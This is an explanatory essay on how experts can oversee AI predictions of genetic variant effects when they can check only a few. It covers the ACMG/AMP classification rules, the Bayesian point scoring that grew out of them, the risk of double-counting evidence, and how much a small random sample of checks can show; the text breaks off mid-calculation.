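# Overseeing AI judgments when experts can check only a few: the case of genetic variant classification

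## The problem and the genetic example

Variant classification means deciding whether a particular difference in a person's DNA causes disease. Laboratories do it for people with a family history of cancer, children with unexplained illnesses and couples planning a pregnancy. The work is slow because a specialist has to gather and weigh several kinds of evidence for each variant. Programs that predict the effect of a DNA change are much faster, and since September 2026 their predictions have covered every possible single-letter change in the human genome. Experts have reviewed only a tiny fraction of those changes, so geneticists have had to work out how far to rely on a program's output when no person has reviewed the variant.

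### The gap in scale

The human genome is about 3 billion letters long, written in a four-letter alphabet. A variant is a difference between a person's DNA and the reference sequence, the standard copy that geneticists compare against. Each letter can change into any of three others, so there are about 9 billion possible single-letter variants. The AI company Google DeepMind has published predictions for all of them in a one-petabyte dataset that academic researchers can search through a website (*AlphaGenome Atlas*, 2026). The model that made the predictions, AlphaGenome, predicts how a variant alters molecular processes in the cell. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, gives an average of about 27,000 predictions per variant, or about 240 trillion in all.

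ClinVar, an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is the main public record of human judgments about variants. In spring 2026 it held 4,487,623 variants, about one for every 2,000 possible single-letter changes. The true ratio is slightly lower because some entries are insertions, deletions or larger changes. *Toward streamline variant classification* reports that 91% of the variants in the January 2024 file were single-letter changes.

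Most of these entries record the opinion of a testing laboratory. Review by a panel of specialists is much rarer. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US-funded programme, organises most such panels. *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* (Shah, Farris and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClinGen's panels had classified 10,527 variants by June 2025, or one in 855,000 of the possible single-letter variants. Two older panels submit their work separately, and ClinVar's submitter list shows 7,431 classifications from the panel for hereditary breast cancer and 1,714 from the panel for hereditary bowel cancer. Without removing overlaps, the total is roughly 20,000, or one in 460,000.

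Even within the archive, ClinGen's panels had covered only 0.29% of the 3,591,080 variants shown on 30 June 2025 in ClinVar Miner, a search tool built on ClinVar's data.

One panel's process shows why the number is low. *The ClinGen Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease Variant Curation Expert Panel* describes a pilot on 90 variants in seven genes. Two trained curators independently evaluated each variant. Three certified geneticists and an immunologist then independently reviewed the evidence, and the group settled the classification by consensus. *The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen)* (Riggs, 2026) reports that ClinGen had 40 fully approved variant panels in April 2026 and more than 2,700 contributors across all its activities. Even twice as many panels and contributors would hardly change the ratio.

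### Why most variants are rare

A single changed letter in DNA can cause a serious illness. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* gives Tay-Sachs disease and sickle cell anemia as examples. Both can arise from variants in the roughly 2% of the genome that codes for proteins. Sickle cell anemia is caused by a missense variant, which replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. The other 98% includes the sequences that control when and where genes are active, and variants there are harder to interpret.

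Most variants are rare because each begins as a copying error in one person, and only that person's descendants can inherit it. If the variant causes severe disease early in life, there may be no descendants. Most possible single-letter variants are still missing from gnomAD, a reference catalogue that pools DNA data from large studies. Its fourth version covers 807,162 people, and *PanelAppRex aggregates disease gene panels and facilitates sophisticated search* reports 786,500,648 single-letter variants in it, about 9% of those possible. The share is low partly because the data for nine in ten of these people cover little more than the protein-coding regions, so variants elsewhere were less likely to be found.

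Genetic variants are hard to classify mainly because many are rare. If a variant occurs in only one family, geneticists cannot compare a thousand carriers with a thousand non-carriers to see who falls ill. They have to use indirect evidence, and when a laboratory first finds a variant, a prediction is often the only evidence available.

### The five categories

The professional standard for combining the evidence is a set of rules from two American bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology. They published these ACMG/AMP rules in 2015. The rules sort variants into five categories, which *Insights Into RP2‐Associated Retinopathy* lists with their class numbers:

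- benign (class 1), meaning harmless
- likely benign (class 2)
- variant of uncertain significance, or VUS (class 3)
- likely pathogenic (class 4)
- pathogenic (class 5), meaning disease-causing

The evidence includes how common the variant is in the population, whether it is inherited along with the disease in a family, what symptoms carriers have, how the altered gene behaves in laboratory tests, and what computer programs predict about its effects. Many laboratories now assign each item points for or against the variant causing disease, and the total determines the variant's category.

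A laboratory classifies a variant as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS) when the total evidence is too weak to call it pathogenic or benign, either because there is almost no evidence or because there is plenty but it conflicts. The laboratory is then abstaining, which is the normal outcome for a missense variant. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the VUS share at over 90% of missense variants across about 4,000 disease-associated genes.

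More data has not by itself reduced the VUS share. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* compares ClinVar's contents for 24 cancer genes in March 2022 and March 2024. The number of variants grew by 52%, while the VUS share went from 77.4% to 77.1%. The archive gained about three uncertain variants in these genes for every settled one. The share differs a good deal between genes. For three cholesterol genes in December 2025, the counts in *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* give a VUS share of 34%, and submitters disagreed on a further 11% of variants.

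Abstaining avoids a wrong verdict, but doctors cannot use a VUS in diagnosis or treatment. Tejura and colleagues note that these results confuse and distress patients, and that people whose ancestries are underrepresented in genetic research receive a disproportionate number of them.

### What a wrong call does to a patient

A false pathogenic call can make people believe they carry a disease risk they do not have. It can lead to years of needless screening or preventive surgery, and relatives who share the variant may get the same advice. If the patient is already ill, the false answer can also end the search for the true cause.

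*SCN9A should not be considered an epilepsy gene* describes a ClinVar entry that looks like such an error. A hospital laboratory in Brazil found a variant in the gene *SCN9A* in one patient with seizures and delayed development, and submitted it as likely pathogenic for epilepsy. The submission included no family data. The same variant appears 26 times in gnomAD, in healthy people.

The opposite error is a benign call on a harmful variant. A woman with a high inherited risk of breast cancer then misses the screening that might have caught a tumour early, and her relatives have no reason to seek a test. An outdated VUS label can do the same damage. *Unrecognised actionability for breast cancer risk variants identified in a national-level review* examines this danger by comparing variants that Australian family cancer clinics still had on file as VUS with ClinVar's newer classifications and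 the current rules for each gene.

For couples who take a genetic test before pregnancy, either mistake can affect whether and how they have a child. *The impact of VUS reclassification on reproductive decision making* examines the 113 genes recommended for such tests and counts the variants that one laboratory had classified as VUS and another as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The advice to a couple with one of these variants could depend on which laboratory they used.

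### ClinVar and its stars

Riggs explains that ClinVar only aggregates and reports what submitters send, and that it accepts the vast majority of submissions. Its staff do not classify variants, and NIH does not independently verify the submissions. ClinVar keeps the earlier version when a laboratory revises a classification, and displays the conflict when laboratories disagree. Submissions come from 95 countries, but two American companies, Labcorp Genetics and Ambry Genetics, account for 3.8 million of the 6.8 million submissions, so the archive depends heavily on how these two laboratories apply the rules.

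A star rating shows how much review a classification has had:

- Four stars mark a classification from a practice guideline.
- Three stars mark one from an expert panel. The panel has to apply for this status, and ClinGen reviews the application.
- Two stars mean that two or more submitters agree and have made their criteria clear.
- One star means a single submitter with stated criteria.
- Entries without stated criteria get no stars.

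ClinVar's documentation describes the top two grades, and *Benchmarking of variant pathogenicity prediction methods using a population genetics approach* covers the rest.

Panel review can change labels. In *Development of RS1-specific ACMG/AMP variant classification criteria with pilot variant curation*, specialists wrote detailed rules for a gene behind an inherited eye disease and applied them to 47 variants already in ClinVar, which changed the labels of 21. Most changes were modest, such as from pathogenic to likely pathogenic, and none moved a variant between the disease-causing and harmless sides.

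The stars describe the review process and don't measure how likely a label is to be right. According to Riggs, ClinGen's panels focus on difficult variants and on disagreements between laboratories. *Benchmarking of variant pathogenicity prediction methods using a population genetics approach* found that, on a measure of harmfulness drawn from population data, benign variants with three stars looked no different from VUS, while benign variants with fewer stars separated well. The panels' focus on hard cases may explain this odd result, since the benign variants they review would tend to be less obviously benign. It also means that the best-checked variants are not representative of the rest.

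### Three kinds of AI at work

Variant effect predictors reduce a variant to one number. REVEL and AlphaMissense do this for missense variants. The Atlas comes with a broader score, AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI), which combines the outputs of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense and covers the whole genome. AVI ranks variants by predicted impact, so a score of 10 places a variant in the top 10% and a score of 30 places it in the top 0.1%. The top 0.1% alone contains 9 million variants, twice as many as ClinVar holds, and a doctor cannot tell from the rank how many of them cause disease. Under the ACMG/AMP rules, a predictor's score counts as one type of evidence, called computational evidence. ClinVar's submission rules exclude classifications based on computational predictions alone.

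Models of molecular effects give more detail. For example, AlphaGenome predicts whether a variant will disturb splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and rejoins the working copy of a gene before it makes a protein. Kahn describes a patient with a severe form of epilepsy whose case was unsolved. Researchers at the Broad Institute used the AVI score to search the patient's genome again and found a variant in the gene *DNM1*. The model predicted that the variant created a false splice site in a version of the gene found only in the brain, which would make the protein 13 amino acids longer. Earlier blood tests had been inconclusive because blood cells barely use that stretch of the gene. Laboratory experiments confirmed the prediction, and the variant's classification then changed to likely pathogenic.

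Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome is not validated or approved for any clinical use. Žiga Avsec, who leads the company's genomics work, told reporters that the model handles splicing well but can miss effects in enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity from a distance. He added that the Atlas is less accurate overall than AlphaFold, the company's model of protein structure.

Language models can instead read the papers that mention a variant and apply the classification rules to what they find. ClinGen is preparing its data for them. Shah and colleagues describe an index of 707,627 passages about variants, taken from 48,457 open-access articles, from which such a system could draw evidence. They expect AI agents to take part in classification, some of them autonomously. The expert panels still have authority over the classifications. According to NHGRI, the US genome institute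 that funds most of ClinGen, the US Food and Drug Administration recognised ClinGen's expert classifications as a valid source in December 2018. ClinGen also offers a calculator that applies the rules automatically, but its output is only provisional.

People formally make every final decision, but the programs have a large influence because they select which variants a person looks at. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* describes a project in which an algorithm searched old patient data for missed diagnoses and flagged 310 variants. A bioinformatician spent about five minutes on each and rejected all but 57, most often because the patient's symptoms did not match the gene. A second review left 45. This kind of review catches false alarms, but it cannot catch harmful variants that the algorithm missed, because reviewers never see them. Reviewers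 could not check every variant either, since 9 billion variants at five minutes each would take 375,000 years of full-time work.

Kahn reports a test on solved cases in which the AVI score placed the known cause among a patient's top 50 candidates 29.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CADD, an older ranking method. A reviewer who stopped at AVI's top 50 would still have missed the cause in about seven in ten cases.

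### Trust in the judgments that nobody checks

Supervising such systems is an example of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI when its work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. In genetics, the main problem is the number of variants. A panel can check almost any single variant given enough time, though for some the evidence will not support a verdict.

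Any test of a predictor needs ground truth, the answers that the testers treat as correct. Here these are mostly expert classifications from ClinVar, which are limited in number and can be wrong. *Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* filtered the July 2025 ClinVar archive for single-letter protein variants that had at least one star and a definite label. This left 171,196 variants, of which 31% were pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

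Geneticists can use ground truth to calibrate a predictor, which means converting its raw score into a probability that matches how often the judgment is right. If a calibrated predictor gives 1,000 variants a 90% chance of being pathogenic, about 900 of them should be.

The translation depends on the prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone considers the score. Suppose a predictor flags 90% of pathogenic variants and 5% of benign ones. In a test set where 31% of variants are pathogenic, 89% of its flags will be correct. Where only 1% of variants are pathogenic, 15% of its flags will be correct, even though its error rates are the same. A predictor can therefore do well on ClinVar's labelled variants and poorly elsewhere.

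Success on checked cases is a reason to trust the judgments nobody will check, to the extent that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones. In genetics, the two groups clearly differ. ClinGen's 10,527 classifications came from just over 140 genes. Laboratories submit variants from the people they happen to test, in the genes they already suspect. The Atlas also covers the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins, where there are far fewer settled answers to test it against.

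## How the strength of different evidence is weighed

A laboratory classifying a variant usually has several findings of unequal quality, such as a family history, a cell experiment and a computer program's score. The ACMG/AMP rules set how much each kind of finding counts. Researchers later translated these weights into odds and then into points, so a laboratory can calculate how certain its conclusion should be. It can also calculate how much the conclusion would change if an assumption behind it were wrong.

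### The 2015 rules

*Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) describes how a committee of laboratory directors and clinicians wrote the rules for classifying variants. The committee surveyed more than 100 laboratories in the United States and Canada, and eleven shared the protocols they already used. The committee drew up 28 criteria from these protocols and tested the criteria on variants that its members or others had already classified. It set the weight of each criterion by expert opinion and consensus.

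Each criterion belongs to a strength tier. Evidence that a variant is pathogenic can be supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Evidence that it is benign can be supporting, strong or "stand-alone", which is enough by itself. These are the main kinds of evidence, with some of the criteria for each:

| Kind of evidence | Towards pathogenic | Towards benign |
|---|---|---|
| Population frequency | Absent from population databases (moderate) | More common than the disease allows (strong); frequency above 5% (stand-alone) |
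| Family inheritance | New in the patient, with both parents confirmed (strong); several affected relatives carry it (supporting) | Affected relatives do not carry it (strong) |
| Patient's symptoms | Highly specific to one genetic disease (supporting) | Patient has another genetic explanation (supporting) |
| Laboratory function | Well-established test shows damage (strong) | Well-established test shows no damage (strong) |
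| Type of change | Should destroy the gene's product, where such a loss is known to cause the disease (very strong) | Missense variant in a gene where mainly shortened proteins cause disease (supporting) |
| Computation | Programs agree that it is harmful (supporting) | Programs agree that it is harmless (supporting) |

A laboratory can move a criterion to another tier if the data justify it. For example, if several affected relatives share a variant, that is supporting evidence, but the same pattern in several families of different ancestry can count as strong evidence.

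The laboratory then compares its findings with a list of 18 combinations. Three moderate findings, or one strong and one moderate, make a variant likely pathogenic. Two strong findings make it pathogenic. If no combination fits, the variant remains a VUS.

The committee defined "likely" as more than 90% certainty and admitted that the figure was arbitrary. An international cancer guideline had used 95%, but the committee thought that doctors and patients would accept a slightly higher chance of error. Laboratories widely adopted the rules. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories reported using the five categories.

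### Why computer predictions counted least

The committee put computational evidence in the supporting tier because the programs of the time were not very accurate. Most missense predictors were right about 65–80% of the time on known disease variants, and they tended to misclassify harmless changes as damaging. Their performance also differed greatly between genes, and most had not been validated against well-established pathogenic variants.

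Of the 16 missense prediction programs that Richards and colleagues list, 11 relied at least partly on evolutionary conservation, meaning how little a position in a protein has changed across species. A twelfth, Condel, combined the outputs of three of those 11. Because these programs shared much of their input, agreement among them is much weaker evidence than agreement among programs that use different data.

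The rules therefore allow a laboratory to count computational evidence only once, however many programs it runs. If the programs disagree, the laboratory should leave their predictions out. The committee also advised against classifying any variant on predictions alone.

### From tiers to odds

Odds make the weighing easier to follow. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or one pathogenic variant for every nine benign ones. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears for pathogenic variants than for benign ones. Bayes' rule connects them:

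posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds once the evidence is in. When there are several independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply.

In 2018 Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues looked for likelihood ratios that would reproduce the committee's 18 combinations (*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*). They assumed that each tier's ratio was a fixed power of the ratio one tier below, and tried different powers by computer. When the power was exactly 2, many different combinations in the same category were equally strong. No other power they tried made more than one pair of combinations equally strong.

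In the committee's list, two findings from one tier can often replace one from the next tier up. Likelihood ratios multiply, so if a strong finding equals two moderate ones, its ratio must be the square of the moderate ratio. On this scale, a moderate finding is worth two supporting findings, a strong one four and a very strong one eight.

The 90% threshold then determines the likelihood ratios. The weakest combinations that qualify as "likely pathogenic", such as one strong and one moderate finding, are worth six supporting findings. If the prior is 10%, those six must raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Each supporting finding must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2.08, the sixth root of 81. Very strong evidence is worth eight supporting findings, so its likelihood ratio is 2.08 to the eighth power, or about 350.

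Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker (2020), in *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines*, turned the multiplication into addition by taking logarithms:

likelihood ratio = 350^(points/8)

| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

Evidence that a variant is benign gets negative points. A variant with a total of 6 to 9 points is classified as likely pathogenic, and one with 10 or more as pathogenic. A laboratory can also convert a measured likelihood ratio into points by taking its logarithm to base 2.08, so a ratio of 10 gives about 3.1 points. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* describes this method for comparisons between patients and healthy people.

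The 2015 committee had considered a point system and rejected it. Most of the audience at its 2013 workshop preferred points, but the committee thought exact numbers would imply more knowledge about each criterion than the science supported.

The table can also be used to check the committee's caution about computation. A program that is right about 80% of pathogenic variants and 80% of benign ones flags 80% of the pathogenic variants and 20% of the benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 4, just short of moderate. With 65% accuracy, the ratio is 1.9, just short of supporting. Supporting was therefore a reasonable weight for the programs of 2015. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) later measured the strength of individual predictors' scores. Most groups now count such evidence as moderate at most, according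 to *Clinical Variant Interpretation* (Farris, 2026), a set of teaching slides from the Mayo Clinic.

Points also help when the evidence conflicts. Under the 2015 rules, a variant with contradictory evidence is a VUS, but there is no guidance on how much contradiction that takes. In the points system, a variant with one very strong and two moderate pathogenic findings and one supporting benign finding scores 11, which gives a 99.7% probability of being pathogenic. If a variant has two strong pathogenic findings and one strong benign finding, it scores 4, which gives a probability of 68% and makes it a VUS.

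### The same score under different priors

A point total, like a predictor's flag, is less reliable when the prior is low. A score of 6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 81. With a prior of 10%, the odds become 1/9 × 81 = 9, which is a probability of 90%. With a prior of 1%, they become 1/99 × 81 = 0.82, which is a probability of only 45%. More than half of the variants called likely pathogenic on this score would then be benign. At this prior, a laboratory would need 10 points to pass 90%.

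Tavtigian and colleagues chose 10% for a practical reason: a laboratory that tests a panel of relevant genes in a patient might find about ten variants, of which perhaps one is the cause. Measurements in the breast cancer genes *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* had also given about 10% for missense variants and some other types combined.

The scale only works as intended if the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic is between 10% and about 32%. A variant with no evidence is classified as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS), a category that covers probabilities from 10% to 90%, so the prior can't be below 10%. If the prior were above about 32%, two supporting benign findings would no longer bring the probability below 10%, although the 2015 rules call a variant with those findings likely benign.

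Many searches fall outside this range. Farris puts the number of rare variants in one person's genome at 40,000 to 250,000, and very few of these cause disease. In *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes*, which gives recommendations for laboratories in the UK and Ireland, Garrett, Durkie and colleagues note that a variant needs a higher score if it was found in a much larger set of genes or while the laboratory was looking for something else. The problem is extreme for a program that scores the whole genome, because most of the variants it scores are not linked to a patient, family or suspected disease.

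Tavtigian, Boucher and Biesecker accept that the point system restricts users to a narrow range of priors, and that users can't easily see its Bayesian basis. In principle, a laboratory can use a different prior by keeping the points and recalculating the cut-offs, because changing the prior doesn't affect the likelihood ratios. To do this, it needs a good estimate of the prior for the gene and the setting. Garrett and colleagues reported in 2021 that several groups were working on such estimates.

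Using one common prior also makes classifications consistent. Richards and colleagues wanted each variant to have a single classification based on all the evidence, whether or not the variant explains a particular patient's illness. If every laboratory chose its own prior, two of them could classify the same variant differently on identical evidence. But even with a common prior, the probabilities behind the classifications will still be wrong wherever the true prior is far from 10%.

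### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent within both the pathogenic and the benign variants, so that one finding doesn't make another more likely in either group. Predictors that share inputs don't meet this condition.

Suppose one predictor provides a moderate finding, with a likelihood ratio of 4.33, and a second predictor that uses the same inputs agrees. If the second always agrees with the first, its answer adds no information and the correct ratio is still 4.33. A laboratory that counts both will multiply 4.33 by 4.33 and get 18.7, which overstates the odds by a factor of 4.33 and turns a moderate finding into a strong one.

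Counting overlapping predictors as separate evidence can change a variant's category. A variant with one moderate prediction and one independent moderate finding scores 4 points. With a prior of 10%, its probability of being pathogenic is 68%, so it is classified as a variant of uncertain significance. Counting a second predictor that duplicates the first raises the score to 6 and the apparent probability to 90%, so the variant is classified as likely pathogenic even though the second predictor added no new information. Predictors that overlap only in part cause a smaller error, but a laboratory can't know how much smaller unless someone tests them together on known variants.

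The 2015 rule that computational evidence counts only once deals with this example. The same evidence can still enter a classification twice in other ways:

- **Location in the protein:** A variant in a critical part of a protein earns moderate evidence for its position. Predictors use position too, so part of their score repeats that finding.
- **Repeated patients:** Richards and colleagues warn that the same patient may appear in several papers, often by overlapping groups of authors. A laboratory that counts papers will then count one patient several times.
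- **Other laboratories' verdicts:** The 2015 rules accepted another laboratory's classification as supporting evidence if the underlying data were unavailable. Farris lists this criterion as discontinued. A laboratory using it could not tell whether the verdict rested on facts it had already counted.
- **Loss of the gene's product:** Laner, in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a talk from April 2026, marks one classification as double counting because it combined the very strong criterion for gene-destroying variants with the criterion for laboratory tests.

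One remedy, taught by Farris, is to cap computational evidence and evidence from location at 4 points combined. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a 2025 study of the heart-rhythm gene *SCN5A*, applied the same limit. Without this cap, a strong location finding and a moderate prediction would total 6 points, enough to classify a variant as likely pathogenic with no evidence from any patient or experiment.

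A cap limits the error from double-counting but doesn't remove it. Two moderate findings add up to exactly 4 points, so this cap lets them count in full even if they are complete duplicates, which leaves the odds 4.33 times too high. A cap can also discard real information when the findings are independent. However, a laboratory can apply it without knowing how strongly the two kinds of evidence overlap, and laboratories usually don't know this.

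Garrett and colleagues added stricter rules. They list pairs of criteria that laboratories may not combine. To protect against a single mistaken finding, they require at least two pieces of evidence before a variant can leave the VUS category, unless it meets the stand-alone benign criterion. They also bar a variant with conflicting evidence from the pathogenic and benign categories, whatever its point total, because the conflict may be a sign of an error in one of the findings, and adding up the points would hide it.

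Selecting among results causes a related error. If a laboratory runs two predictors that each flag 5% of benign variants and then reports whichever result looks worse, it may flag up to 10% of benign variants. Farris recommends choosing one predictor and using only that one.

### Weights that came from expert rules

The figure of 350 follows from the committee's list of combinations, the 90% threshold and a prior probability of 10%, not from counts of how often very strong evidence accompanies disease. If the experts overrated or underrated the evidence, the point system can therefore reproduce their judgments very well and still give the wrong probabilities.

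The fit is good. Tavtigian and colleagues found that 16 of the 18 combinations were consistent with one another. The two exceptions were:

- Two strong findings count as pathogenic under the 2015 rules, but they give only 97.5%, below the 99% that the model requires for that category.
- One very strong and one moderate finding count as likely pathogenic, but they give 99.4%, which is enough for pathogenic.

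Members of the 2015 committee told Tavtigian and colleagues that they had not considered Bayes' rule when they wrote the list. The fit is therefore some evidence that the experts weighed findings coherently, though weaker than it may seem, because the researchers could adjust the power, the value of very strong evidence and the prior to suit the list. The fit also doesn't show whether the overall scale is right. If very strong evidence were really worth 100 to 1, with the other tiers scaled to match, a score of 6 would mean a probability of 78% instead of 90%.

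The model also gives every finding in a tier the same weight. A variant that is new in the patient, a laboratory test that shows damage and a higher frequency among patients all count as 18.7 to 1. Tavtigian and colleagues call this a simplification that may be incorrect. Practice has already moved away from it. Farris's slides show that a variant new in the patient can now count as anything from supporting to very strong evidence.

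The weight given to rarity shows how far off experts' weights can be. In 2015 a variant's absence from population databases counted as moderate evidence, worth 4.33 to 1 on the later scale. ClinGen reduced it to supporting evidence in 2020. Everyone carries many rare variants, so rarity does little to separate harmful variants from harmless ones. An early draft of version 4 gave it no points. A variant that had reached 6 points with rarity counted as moderate evidence would score 4 without it, and its probability of being harmful would fall from 90% to 68%.

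Replacing the list of combinations with points has a smaller effect. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied points to 6,606 variants already classified under the 2015 categories, and 299 of them (4.5%) changed category. Of these, 71 moved from pathogenic or likely pathogenic to VUS.

The main reply to this objection is that points make the weights testable, whereas the original tiers had no numbers to check. A researcher can calculate the likelihood ratio from how often a finding appears for known pathogenic and known benign variants, then correct the points. This correction depends on the known variants being classified accurately, and some of those classifications relied on the same kind of evidence.

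### Where "benign" begins

Sources agree on the cut-offs for likely pathogenic and pathogenic but not on the ones for benign. A variant counts as benign at:

- **−4 or lower** in draft version 4, as Laner presents it. Likely benign runs from −3 to −1.
- **−6 or lower** in the 2021 recommendations by Garrett and colleagues and in Farris's 2026 slides. Likely benign runs from −5 to −1.
- **−7 or lower** in two 2025 studies that used the Tavtigian point system, *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes* and *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*. The fertility study counts −1 as likely benign, while the *BRCA2* study counts it as uncertain.

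Most of the disagreement comes from how low the probability of pathogenicity must be for a variant to count as benign. The 2015 rules gave no figure, and the Bayesian model assumed less than 0.1%. With a prior of 10%, a score of −6 gives 0.14% and a score of −7 gives 0.07%, so a strict reading requires −7. Version 4 raises the limit to 1%. A score of −3 gives 1.2% and a score of −4 gives 0.6%, so −4 is the highest whole-number score that qualifies.

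A variant with −5 points is therefore benign under the draft and likely benign under the other scales, although the evidence is the same. Anyone who uses "benign" labels to test a predictor needs to know which scale produced them.

### Draft version 4

ACMG and AMP, which wrote the 2015 rules, are preparing the new standard with the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen. ACMG (2025) announced that the standard would keep the five categories and assess evidence with points on a Bayesian basis. According to Laner, its goals include clearer criteria, avoiding double counting, and guidance on combining pathogenic and benign evidence. Decision trees replace many of the general warnings in the 2015 rules, so two people with the same data should reach the same score more often.

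ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a set of notes by the developers of a variant classification program, describes an early draft in some detail. The codes and values may have changed since, but the notes show how the draft handles several of the problems above:

- **Population frequency:** A laboratory estimates how common a variant could be if it caused the disease. A variant at one to three times that frequency gets −1 point, at three to ten times −3, and at ten times or more −6.
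- **Predictions for missense variants:** The laboratory chooses a predictor for the gene before it looks at the variant, which prevents it from picking the most convenient score. It then reads the points from a table for that predictor and compares the variant with known variants nearby.
- **Effects on splicing:** A missense variant may also disturb splicing. The laboratory assesses both effects but counts only the one with the higher score.
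- **Uncertain variants:** The VUS category has three parts, low (0 to 1 point), mid (2 to 3) and high (4 to 5). With a prior of 10%, the probabilities run from 10% at 0 points to 81% at 5, so the single label hides large differences.

The draft also caps the scores. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format for the new standard, arranges the evidence in groups and subgroups. At each level, a program adds the scores, limits the total to a maximum and rounds fractions down. In the example, two sets of observations in affected people score 2.5 and 3 points, and the cap reduces their total from 5.5 to 5.

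Some variants will need less evidence under version 4 than before. A single supporting benign finding gives −1 point and a probability of pathogenicity of about 5%, which is enough to classify a variant as likely benign. The 2015 rules required two such findings, and Garrett and colleagues refuse to classify a variant on one. Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* that some pilot participants objected to classifications based on a single finding.

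Predictive evidence can also carry much more weight than in 2015, when predictions were worth the equivalent of 1 point. One missense variant in the pilot reached 8 points, enough to be classified as likely pathogenic, on predictive data alone. Such data can include known variants nearby as well as a program's score, so a single program did not necessarily decide the case. The added weight makes the prior more important, because 8 points give a 97.5% probability that a variant is pathogenic with a prior of 10%, but only 78% with a prior of 1%.

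ELLA's developers expected the new standard, version 4, in 2024, but it still appears to be a draft in late 2026. ClinGen launched a calculator for the pilot in April 2025, and ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2025) records changes to the evidence codes later that month and again in August. Biesecker and colleagues planned to open a third phase of the pilot to everyone from March 2026. ClinGen labels the calculator as unsuitable for clinical use. Until the final version is released, laboratories work with the 2015 rules and ClinGen's later amendments.

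## What a small sample of checks can prove

When people can't check all of an AI system's outputs, they can check a random sample and estimate how many of the rest are wrong. A laboratory can use the evidence points described above to measure how certain it can be about one variant, and sampling theory to measure how certain it can be about a whole collection. Its certainty about the collection depends on how many outputs people check, how they choose them and how often they make mistakes when checking.

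### The rule of three

Suppose a geneticist checks 300 randomly chosen outputs from an AI system and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero, because a sample can miss rare errors. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, a single random check has a 1 − p chance of finding no error, and n checks have a (1 − p)^n chance of finding none.

The geneticist can then ask how high the error rate would have to be for a clean sample to be only 5% likely:

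(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a geneticist who finds no errors in 300 checks can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no errors. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

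Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. The limit is then higher because each subgroup has fewer people. If only 50 of the geneticist's 300 checks were on variants that affect splicing, the limit for splicing variants would be 6%.

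The limit on the error rate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of outputs, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. But the possible number of errors grows with the number of outputs. An error rate of 1% would mean 10,000 errors in a million outputs and 90 million in the 9 billion predictions of the AlphaGenome Atlas. To show that the Atlas had at most a million errors, geneticists would have to check 27,000 random predictions and find no errors. Expert panels have classified fewer variants than that so far, and they did not choose them at random.

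Small samples also often miss rare faults. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 outputs would produce 9 million wrong predictions across 9 billion variants, but 300 random checks would have only a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of including an affected output. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 checks.

### Estimating the error rate and finding the errors

An auditor may check outputs to estimate what share of them is wrong, or to find the wrong ones and correct them. The best way to choose which outputs to check depends on the purpose.

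Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs and marks 10,000 of them as doubtful. Of the 990,000 confident outputs, 0.1% are wrong, which makes 990 errors. Of the doubtful ones, 20% are wrong, which makes 2,000. The overall error rate is 0.3%, and two-thirds of the errors are in the 1% of outputs marked doubtful.

An auditor who can afford 400 checks could draw them at random from the whole million, but only about 4 would fall in the doubtful group. Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of checks in each group, then choosing at random within the group. A rule known as Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) sets it out, the number of checks in a group should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For an outcome that is either right or wrong, the standard deviation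 is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate:

- confident group: 990,000 × 0.0316 ≈ 31,300
- doubtful group: 10,000 × 0.4 = 4,000

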